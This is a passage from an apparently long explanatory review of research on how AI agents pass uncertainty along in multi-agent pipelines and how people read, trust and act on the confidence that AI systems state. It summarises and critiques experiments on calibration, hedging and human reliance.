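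Dreslin and Baweja propose to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them AI outputs that express uncertainty in different ways. In July 2025 they were waiting for ethical approval and had no results. The interviews would establish which formats analysts prefer and how they say they would use them. Kent's colleagues preferred words, so preference is a poor guide to how well a format conveys uncertainty. Dreslin and Baweja suggest a later experiment to compare how accurately analysts decide with each format.

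## Does uncertainty pass from one AI agent to the next?

Several AI agents may have worked on a result before a person sees it. A system that answers research questions might use one agent to plan the work, another to search, a third to read what the search returned and a fourth to write the report. Developers split tasks this way so that each step can have its own instructions, tools and model, but every split adds a handoff.

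Many of these handoffs contain no prose. An agent uses another program by sending a *tool call*, which names the program and supplies the values it needs. A search engine takes a query, and a payment system takes a form with every field filled in. These formats usually have no room for alternatives to the agent's choice.

Suppose an agent reads an invoice with the due date "03/04/2026". It can't tell whether the supplier writes the day or the month first, so it gives 3 April a 55% chance and 4 March a 45% chance. The payment form has one field for the date, and the agent enters 3 April, just as it would have if it had been 99% sure.

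*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using an agent that has to choose between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. The entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.23 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The search engine receives the same query both times, so any risk estimate that uses only the query must also be the same. The next agent can look for other evidence, such as poor search results or the original invoice, but it has no particular reason to look.

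### Five steps at 90%

Suppose five agents handle the invoice. They find it, read the date, match it to an order, check the contract and schedule the payment. Each agent does its own step correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five steps are correct is

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59.$$

The last agent may still report 90%, because it assesses only its own step, and for that step the 90% is perfectly calibrated. But a manager who needs to be 80% sure before approving a payment, and who takes the 90% as the chance that the whole job is right, will approve payments she should have checked. If that chance is really 59%, reading it as 90% adds about 0.10 to the expected Brier score. This is nearly twenty times the increase from replacing a probability with the official American term "unlikely" when the reader knows the scale.

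Shared errors change the figure. Suppose 5% of the invoices are corrupted copies, on which all five agents fail. For each agent still to be right 90% of the time overall, it must be right on about 94.7% of the other invoices. If its mistakes on those are independent, the chance that all five steps are correct is

$$0.95\times 0.947^5\approx 0.72.$$

As in the earlier ten-step example, the agents' confidences alone don't determine the figure. It could be anywhere from 50%, if no two agents ever failed on the same invoice, to 90%, if they all failed on the same invoices.

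### Confidence laundering

When an agent turns an uncertain choice into a valid tool call or a completed form, later agents may trust it more than the evidence warrants. For example, a payment order with every field filled in looks as if someone has checked it. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*. They argue that better confidence estimates at each step won't solve the problem if the next agent never receives them, so agents have to pass on their uncertainty with the result.

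To test ways of sending uncertainty, the researchers gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, questions from HotpotQA, the set used in the RLCR experiment. For each question, the model wrote a web search query, read the results and answered, 20 times over. The researchers used the semantic entropy of its answers to label the question as high or low in uncertainty. A second program then tried to recover that label from what it received.

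| What the second program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| The answer and a score | 0.67 | 77% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.79 | 79% |
| The answer and the model's internal activations | 0.87 | 89% |

The results fit the argument but support it only weakly. The comparison comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper gives no sample size or error bars for it. The second program predicted how much the first model's answers varied, not whether they were right, and it made no decision that the uncertainty could have improved. In a related analysis of 600 questions, about 79% counted as highly uncertain. If the proportion was similar in this test, a program that labelled every question "high" would have been as accurate as the description in words and more accurate than the score.

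The test also doesn't show that a single number is a poor way to send uncertainty. The researchers made the labels from semantic entropy, so the second program could have recovered the labels almost perfectly if it had been sent the entropy. The score they sent evidently contained much less information about the labels. But computing the entropy takes 20 runs per question, which a developer may not want to pay for.

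### What can carry the doubt?

An agent could send its uncertainty about the invoice in at least four forms.

| Carrier | For the invoice | Can a person read it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 3 April, 55% | Yes | Leaves out the other date and the reason for doubt |
| Sentence | "Probably 3 April, but possibly 4 March if the month comes first" | Yes | Depends on wording, and later agents may rewrite it |
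| Structured fields | 3 April: 55%; 4 March: 45%; reason: date format unclear | Yes | Both agents need to use the same fields |
| Internal representations | Numbers from the model's activations | No | Requires access to the model and a compatible receiver |

How an agent passes on its uncertainty can change what the next agent does. Suppose a payment is due on either 3 April (55% likely) or 4 March (45% likely). Paying by 4 March costs 5 in lost interest, while missing a 4 March deadline costs a late fee of 100. An agent that receives only "3 April" waits until then, at an average cost of 45. If it also receives "55%", it has a reason to ask someone. If it receives both dates with their probabilities, it can pay by 4 March without asking, because paying early is worthwhile whenever the chance of the fee is above 5%.

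A sentence can give the same information, but repeated paraphrasing can turn "could be" into "is". If each agent also passes on its predecessors' doubts in full and adds its own, the last one has a lot of text to process, which takes time and money. Structured fields avoid most of the paraphrasing, but their designer has to anticipate the kinds of doubt that matter. A form with room for two dates won't help if the agent has read the wrong supplier's invoice. Shi and colleagues did not test structured fields.

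They accept that scores and sentences are good enough when a risk is simple or easy to describe. When a person has to inspect the handoff, they recommend adding a readable summary to the internal representations. The person then depends on the summary, so the system's designer has to check that it matches the numbers.

An agent can also try to resolve its doubt before the handoff. It could ask the supplier about the date format, or send the invoice to a stronger model. The payment form would still contain a single date, but that date would be much less uncertain. This works when the answer is easy to get and the agent can recognise that it needs one.

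### When the number arrives and its meaning doesn't

A probability can mislead the agent that receives it even if the number hasn't changed along the way. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* and concluded that uncertainty often loses its meaning at a handoff before anyone has altered the number. They therefore want each uncertainty signal to come with a record of what it is about, what decision it is for, whose uncertainty it expresses and who will use it.

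They call one failure *structural flattening*. Suppose the agent that reads the invoice is 55% sure of the date, 99% sure of the amount and 98% sure of the bank account. If the next system has a single field for confidence, it may store "55%" without recording that the figure refers to the date. A later agent might then check the amount instead of the date.

Three other failures can occur even when the label is intact:

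- *Object drift* occurs when an agent applies the number to something else. A 99% chance that the software read the characters on the invoice correctly becomes a 99% chance that the company owes the money.
- *Semantic drift* occurs when a conversion changes what the number means. Nine out of ten repeated answers agree, and the next agent records a 90% chance that the answer is true.
- *Role mismatch* occurs when a number made for one use starts to serve another. A score that staff used to decide which invoices to check first becomes the pass mark for automatic payment.

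Role mismatch is easy to overlook because the score may have worked well in its original use, which required only good discrimination. Applying an automatic pass mark to the score also requires calibration.

Xia and colleagues observe that a single score fits almost any interface, while a range or a set of alternatives needs a receiver that can use it. A team that improves one agent's uncertainty estimate may therefore see no benefit until it also changes the next agent. Uncertainty can also be lost in storage. If the system saves "3 April" as the supplier's usual payment date, agents may rely on it months later, when nobody can trace it to an ambiguous invoice.

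### Adding inherited risk to an agent's own

The simplest response to the five-step problem is to calculate the risk that each agent inherits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, do this with a formula that needs no training. An agent's output is correct if the agent makes no mistake of its own and accepts no mistake from the messages it reads. Assuming that these events are independent, the chance that the output of agent $v$ is wrong is

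$$r_v=1-(1-u_v)\prod_p(1-a_{pv}\,r_p).$$

Here $u_v$ is the chance that agent $v$ makes its own mistake, $r_p$ is the chance that the message from agent $p$ is wrong, and $a_{pv}$ is the chance that agent $v$ accepts that message if it is wrong. If five agents work in a row, each has a 10% chance of making a new mistake, and none checks the message it receives ($a=1$), the formula gives a 41% risk of error at the end, or the same 59% reliability as before. If each agent rejects half of the mistakes it receives, reliability after five steps is 82%. Adding more agents barely lowers it further, because the checks remove old mistakes about as fast as the agents add new ones.

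One of Liu and colleagues' cases shows how much inherited uncertainty can matter. Three agents tried to work out how many hours each of four painters had spent on a house, and a fourth agent summarised their answers. Two of the three divided the hours by four, though the correct answer, 189, required no division. The summariser sided with them, rejected the correct answer, and estimated its own risk of error at 10%. The table shows the formula's inputs.

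| Agent | Answer | Estimated risk | Acceptance by the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.25 (wrong) | 20% | 90% |
| Science | 47.25 (wrong) | 30% | 90% |
| Code | 189 (right) | 5% | 30% |

The summariser's total risk is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.05), or about 47%. A user who accepts a 10% risk but not a 40% one would now check the answer.

The same case also shows what the formula misses. It treats the first two agents' risks as independent, although both agents made the same mistake. If their mistakes always overlapped, the total would be about 35%. The formula also adds nothing for the summariser's decision to reject the correct answer. With an agent's own risk held fixed, each further message it reads can only raise the total. This holds even if the message comes from an independent agent that reached the same result, which a person would normally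 find reassuring.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on four-agent systems using school maths (GSM8K), medical questions (MedQA) and programming (MBPP+). In the sequential version, each agent built on the previous one. In the hierarchical version, a summariser combined three experts' answers. In the decentralised version, agents read others' solutions before proposing their own. The table shows AUROC for the final answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, first using only the last agent's stated confidence and then using the formula.

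| Arrangement | Maths: last agent | Maths: formula | Medicine: last agent | Medicine: formula | Programming: last agent | Programming: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Hierarchical | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Decentralised | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On school maths, the last agent's own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The formula helped in every case in this table, but the average gains were smaller with other models and with another confidence measure, and in two of the hierarchical maths tests it made discrimination worse. Across all the main comparisons, the median improvement in AUROC was about 7%. The formula also improved the scores of agents in the middle of the chain by about 6% on average, and a warning at that stage could stop a mistake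 before other agents build on it.

The acceptance values came from the agents' own reports of how far they had adopted each message. When a message was wrong, the receiving agent repeated the error in 5% of cases where it reported the least acceptance and in 97% where it reported the most. Yet when the researchers replaced every report with full acceptance, AUROC for Qwen3-8B usually fell by less than 0.01, so most of the benefit came from simply counting earlier agents' risk.

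The calculated risks can help a user decide which answers to check first. But because none of these tests measured calibration, comparing the 47% with a decision threshold would be a role mismatch unless a developer had corrected the scale against recorded outcomes.

### Passing on the alternatives

A risk score can show the next agent that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't help the agent find a better one. To help with that, the first agent in *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends a list of possible answers. Each answer comes with the probability the first agent gives it and a compressed copy of the model's internal activations for that answer. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network multiplies each probability by a factor and rescales the results to add up to 1.

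For the invoice, the weights would start at 55% for 3 April and 45% for 4 March. Suppose the next agent finds that the supplier has an office in London, and that this is nine times as probable if the supplier writes the day first as it is if the supplier writes the month first. The odds of 55:45 become 11:1, and the chance of 3 April rises to about 92%. This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 9, except that LProp's network has to learn the factor for each piece of evidence from training data. An agent that received only "55%" could have treated the date as doubtful, but it might not have connected the supplier's address to the date.

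In the experiments, the first agent saw evidence that the second never saw. The second received the list, then more evidence in stages. The table compares LProp's AUROC with the best of four earlier methods for tracking uncertainty across steps.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: best earlier method | Qwen3-8B: LProp | Mistral 7B: best earlier method | Mistral 7B: LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
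| StrategyQA (yes/no, several steps) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The answers also improved, though by very different amounts. On mathematics, Mistral's answer score rose from 0.47 with the best earlier method to 0.59 with LProp, while Qwen's stayed at about 0.89. LProp processed the least text in all eight tests, on average 61% less than a method that stores explanations and prompts the model to reflect on them.

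Part of this lead may come from training, because LProp learns from labelled examples for each task and model. So a further experiment with Qwen3-8B kept the trained approach and changed what the first agent sent. On all four tasks, LProp gave more correct final answers than handoffs containing only probabilities or only a text summary of up to 128 tokens. It also corrected more of the initially wrong answers. The handoff with only probabilities comes closest to a test of structured fields, but real structured fields could also include the reason for the doubt, which might narrow LProp's lead.

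For now, few organisations could use such a handoff. It needs the sending model's internal activations, which companies that sell access through a chat interface don't provide. The carriers also don't transfer directly between models, so a system that combines models from different developers would have to use scores, text or fields instead. The experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the benefit could be smaller or larger with the much stronger models that run most agents today.

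### What a carrier cannot supply

Even a perfect handoff passes on only the uncertainty that the first agent has. In the long tasks that Lin and colleagues tested, stated confidence had no consistent advantage over a step counter, so sending it to the next agent would often have added little. They also found that errors were linked because each step starts from the agent's earlier output. This contradicts the independence that PropUQ-MAS assumes.

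Some uncertainty comes from outside the model. If a price database is out of date one day in twenty, studying the model's activations won't reveal this, so the agent that uses the price needs a record of the database's errors. Lin and colleagues want researchers to measure calibration at several checkpoints in a run to catch overconfidence that appears only late. A supervisor could then learn whether "70% likely to succeed" is as reliable at step 40 as at step 5.

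They also argue that the decision to step in should depend on how much an intervention would improve the outcome, rather than on the chance of failure. Two payments might each have a 40% chance of going wrong, one because the due date is ambiguous and the other because the bank's system often rejects transfers. A call to the supplier would clear up the due date but wouldn't prevent a rejected transfer. If the system passes on only "40%" for each payment, a person with time for one call can't tell which payment to call about.

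## Do people take in the confidence that an AI system states?

However many agents have worked on a result, a person usually reads it in the end and judges how likely it is to be right. Most chatbot answers don't give a numerical probability, so readers have to rely on the wording, the length and how well informed the answer sounds. Researchers can test these judgments by asking readers for a probability and scoring it the same way they score the model's.

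### What readers make of an ordinary answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for three models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. They then had the models explain their answers, showed the explanations to 122 people and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence.

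| Whose confidence | ECE: GPT-3.5 | ECE: PaLM 2 | ECE: GPT-4o mini | AUROC: GPT-3.5 | AUROC: PaLM 2 | AUROC: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers', matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The choice of questions probably accounts for some of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual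 accuracy would have looked overconfident. That expectation can't explain the poor discrimination, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked.

Knowing the subject didn't seem to help either. On the exam questions, people who expected to score above 50% in a subject were no better at judging the model's answers than people who expected to score lower.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, with 179 people, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers were most confident after a long explanation and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Yet their AUROC across the three models was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Longer explanations from a chatbot may therefore raise people's confidence in its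 wrong answers about as much as in its right ones.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Readers do respond to stated confidence. In the second experiment, answers began with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose at each step. The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence. To simulate a model that states its confidence accurately, they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher.

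The matched wording closed about one to two thirds of the discrimination gap between readers and models. This suggests that much of the original loss happened when the model wrote its explanation rather than when people read it. Readers' calibration also improved. GPT-4o mini was underconfident on these questions, and its readers ended up slightly better calibrated than the model.

These results look somewhat better than they should, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. The researchers also prompted the model to explain why it was unsure even when it wasn't, so it sometimes invented reasons for doubt. In one case it had correctly chosen option A on a physics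 question, but its short "not sure" explanation ended with D as the answer. Some of the fall in readers' confidence may have come from such arguments and not from the phrase.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the kind of hedge chatbots already used. They gave 404 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk eight yes/no medical questions and let them look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong.

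One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
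| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced confidence and agreement, while the smaller reductions from impersonal hedges were not significant. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so these results do not show that the word "I" makes the difference. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, both kinds of hedge lowered confidence. Agreement fell more with impersonal hedges (from 85% to 71%) than with first-person ones (from 80% to 73%).

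The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The experiment therefore measures how people react to the words, not how well they would use hedges that tracked a model's real confidence. The model's age matters less than it would in a test of accuracy, because the researchers wrote the hedges themselves. But people's expectations of chatbots may have changed since the experiment took place in September 2023.

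Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found that people reacted far more strongly to similar phrases. 4% of people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Each experiment had 25 participants, so one person accounts for four percentage points and small differences between phrases mean little. The contrast with Kim's results is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that Zhou's participants saw simulated trivia answers with little to judge by except the phrase, whereas Kim's read a full medical explanation with links to sources. If so, a hedge has less effect when a fluent explanation follows it, which would fit the effect of length that Steyvers and colleagues found.

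In Kim's experiment, people rated their confidence in unhedged answers at nearly 4 out of 5, although half of those answers were wrong. Hedging some answers did not make people more confident in the rest. In the groups that saw both kinds, confidence in the unhedged answers was 3.88 and 3.95, about the same as in the group that saw no hedges. People seem to have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence even when they had seen no hedged answers.

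### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who isn't sure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how often people do this when an AI answer is available. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could leave any blank.

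Some participants could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun. The researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong. After the first experiment, they replaced its live answers with one of three it had given earlier. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. In the rows marked "paid", participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

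| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b (replication) | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer always shown), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
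| 4 (AI answer always shown), paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only the second experiment measured people's confidence. Without payment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 for those with no AI and 76 for those with it. If the scale is read as a percentage, the confidence of people without AI roughly matched their accuracy of 28%, while those with AI were right 10% of the time and so were overconfident by 66 points. The average for people without AI is lowered by ratings from those who declined, but even if all of those ratings had been zero, the average for the rest would have been only about 36.

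Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the payment rule before every question, paid participants asked for AI advice 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 without payment. They also declined more often and answered correctly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would increase declining less among people with access to AI, but declining rose by similar amounts with and without it. People with AI still declined far less often than those without it. Under the payment rule, participants in the third experiment would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it, while declining every question would have lost them nothing.

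If the AI were usually right, people could leave fewer answers blank because they had learned something from it. The questions here were chosen because the AI gets them wrong. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so the AI must have led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right. The scores suggest that most people with AI copied its suggestions. By the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 prepared suggestions was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was half right (a white football shirt with the wrong trim). A person who copied every suggestion would have scored between about 6% and 11%, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

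Sensible delegation could explain the drop in "I don't know" answers, although Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that it can't, because the advice was usually wrong. Whether it was reasonable to trust the tool depends on what people knew when they answered. Participants had no sign from the task that the tool was unreliable, and those who had found chatbots good at film trivia had some reason to trust this one. Marcoccia and colleagues themselves report that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. In the unpaid groups, a wrong guess also carried no penalty, so people had little reason to leave a question blank once a guess was available.

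The design can't show how often people wrongly trust AI in everyday use, where AI answers are much better. If an AI is usually right, fewer "I don't know" responses from people might be an improvement, and the researchers say that nobody has tested whether these responses would fall as steeply. The design also can't show whether hedging would help, because the prepared suggestions were all confident, including one that gave the wrong actress and the wrong car for the heroine of an Italian comedy.

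### Learning what the numbers mean

People might learn to correct an AI system's confidence if they used it for long enough. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. Its answer was counted as right in half of the rounds. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly.

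The researchers divided people into four groups and varied how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy in each. The table shows how often people judged the AI correctly. Someone who always gave the same judgment would have scored about 50%, and a perfect judge about 97%.

| The AI's confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
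| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 rounds to discount the overconfident AI's numbers, even though it was right only about a quarter of the time when it stated 70% confidence. Learning to use reversed confidence was much harder. In that group, 44% of participants were still right in no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. A learning model that Li and Steyvers fitted to people's judgments suggests that these participants had come to ignore the number almost completely, rather than continuing to trust high confidence.

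The same model estimates what people assumed before they had any experience. On average, they expected higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, and they expected an AI that reported 50% to be right about 65% of the time. A new user may therefore trust an AI system more than its stated confidence warrants.

Even the "standard" AI was not calibrated. When it stated 60% confidence, it was right about 96% of the time, as calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used. People in all four groups therefore had to learn what the numbers meant, which in practice meant finding a cut-off. The best cut-off was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one.

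The task was also much easier than learning about a real chatbot. The AI's right and wrong answers hardly overlapped in confidence (AUROC above 0.99), whereas GPT-3.5's internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 in the experiment on explanations. People learn less from each round of feedback when confidence is a weaker signal of whether an answer is right. Chatbot users also often find out late, or never, whether an answer was right.

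A single correction may not be enough either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that commercially available models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. As with OpenAI's o3, a correction learned on hard questions could therefore make calibration worse on easy ones. Correcting for hedges carries the same risk, because their meaning also shifts between sets of questions.

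A user without feedback might try to judge a stated confidence by how the system produced it, but interfaces seldom explain this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on medical questions, some participants complained that they did not understand how the system had determined its certainty. Others trusted the AI and checked nothing, but many participants used its answer as a starting point for their own search.

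### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a common assumption among experts and officials that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Its five experiments presented facts and figures with uncertainty expressed as numbers or in words. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms, except when the only sign of it was a word such as "estimated" or "about". Their trust in the figures fell slightly overall. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* describes the result for numerical uncertainty as harmless, because people became less confident in the figure, as they should, without losing trust in its source.

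*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later experiments. Telling people that a figure was uncertain, without saying by how much, lowered their trust in it more than giving a range did. In one experiment, the vague statement also lowered their trust in the source. The researchers advise against replacing a known range with a general statement that there is "some uncertainty around this figure".

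Averages can hide the people who react badly even to a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research on how people responded when officials gave ranges for environmental health risks. Across those studies, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

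This research concerned statistics and public bodies, so it may not apply to chatbots, but Kim's results are at least compatible with it. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" admits uncertainty without quantifying it. People who saw the phrase were less willing to use the system, although they rated it about as trustworthy as other participants did. Some reluctance was justified, since half of the answers were wrong. A company that earns money from use may still see that reluctance as a reason to avoid such hedges, which would add to the pressure from annotators who prefer confident answers.

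A range might be a better way for a chatbot to express uncertainty. Suppose a patient asks about the chance of a side effect, and the evidence supports anything from 10% to 30%. If the chatbot answers "about 20%", the patient may not notice that the figure is uncertain. If it adds that there is some uncertainty, she may trust the figure less but won't know whether the chance could be as high as 30% or 60%. If it answers "between 10% and 30%", she will know how high the chance could be, and her trust will probably fall less.

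## Do people decide better when an AI system gives them a calibrated probability?

A person can understand a probability and still make a poor decision with it. The cost-loss model describes how an ideal decision-maker would benefit from a calibrated probability. Researchers measure how much real people benefit by giving one group the probability and another group something else, then scoring each group's decisions.

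### When only the calibration changes

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test. They trained one neural network to forecast rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. They then corrected both networks' probabilities with *isotonic regression*, which moves them towards the observed frequencies without changing their order. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

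In the rain task, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the network's probability of repayment and could change their rating. Each participant saw only one version of the probabilities and learned the real outcome after every decision.

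Calibration made almost no difference to how closely participants' ratings followed the AI's probabilities. They followed the calibrated probabilities slightly more closely than the uncalibrated ones in the rain task, and slightly less closely in the loan task. Participants reported about the same trust in both versions.

Nizri and colleagues measured how strongly the ratings correlated with the displayed probabilities, not how good the decisions were, so these results don't show that calibration is useless. Someone who cancels far too readily at every probability can still have a perfect correlation. Isotonic regression also keeps the forecasts in order, so a person who responds more strongly to higher numbers will behave much the same before and after it. The loan task paid up to 10 cents for each good decision, and comparing those bonuses would have been more informative.

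Another version of the display took account of *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people deal with risk. In this theory, people respond to a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Earlier researchers had estimated $\gamma=0.71$ for Americans, and at that value a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore adjusted the calibrated probabilities in the opposite direction before displaying them. Their formula displays a calibrated 80% as about 94% and a calibrated 10% as about 5%.

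People's ratings followed these stretched probabilities significantly more closely than the calibrated ones in both tasks. (A 2026 conference abstract with the same title reports the same experiments, so it isn't independent evidence.) But following a number more closely helps only if the number suits the decision. The formula turns a 90% chance of rain into more than 99%. If a couple would move their wedding indoors only when the chance of rain was above 95%, taking the stretched forecast at face value would lead them to move it when they shouldn't.

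### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

Other experiments measured whether people's final answers were correct. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On the eight puzzles where the label matched the advice (high confidence when the system was right, low when it was wrong), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On the seven puzzles where these labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

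The paper calls the first group of puzzles calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but every participant saw both groups and received all the advice from the same system. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was right on eight, which is hardly better than chance. People followed the labels anyway, and did better on the puzzles where the labels were right. This is good evidence that people act on stated confidence, but weaker evidence about how well they would do with a system that was calibrated throughout.

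Li and Steyvers avoided this problem by giving each person only one of five AI systems, which differed in accuracy and discrimination. In each of 100 rounds, the 110 participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and learned which colour was correct.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People alone | People with AI | Ideal user |
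|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column applies a formula from the same paper to a person who is equally sure of all her own answers and accepts the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than hers. Real people can do slightly better, because they know some of their answers are less reliable than others.

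With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better discrimination between its right and wrong answers raised people's final accuracy from 67% to 78%. A system that was right 55% of the time helped more than three of the systems that were right 66% of the time. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so people could accept the 55% of answers that were right and use their own judgment for the rest. If they were right in 57% of the remaining rounds, their overall accuracy would be 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57, or about 81%.

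Participants came within about four points of the ideal user, even though they had to work out for themselves what the numbers meant. But as in *Learning to Trust*, they had feedback after every round, and the best AI systems' confidence was far more informative than a real chatbot's.

### A probability beside the answer

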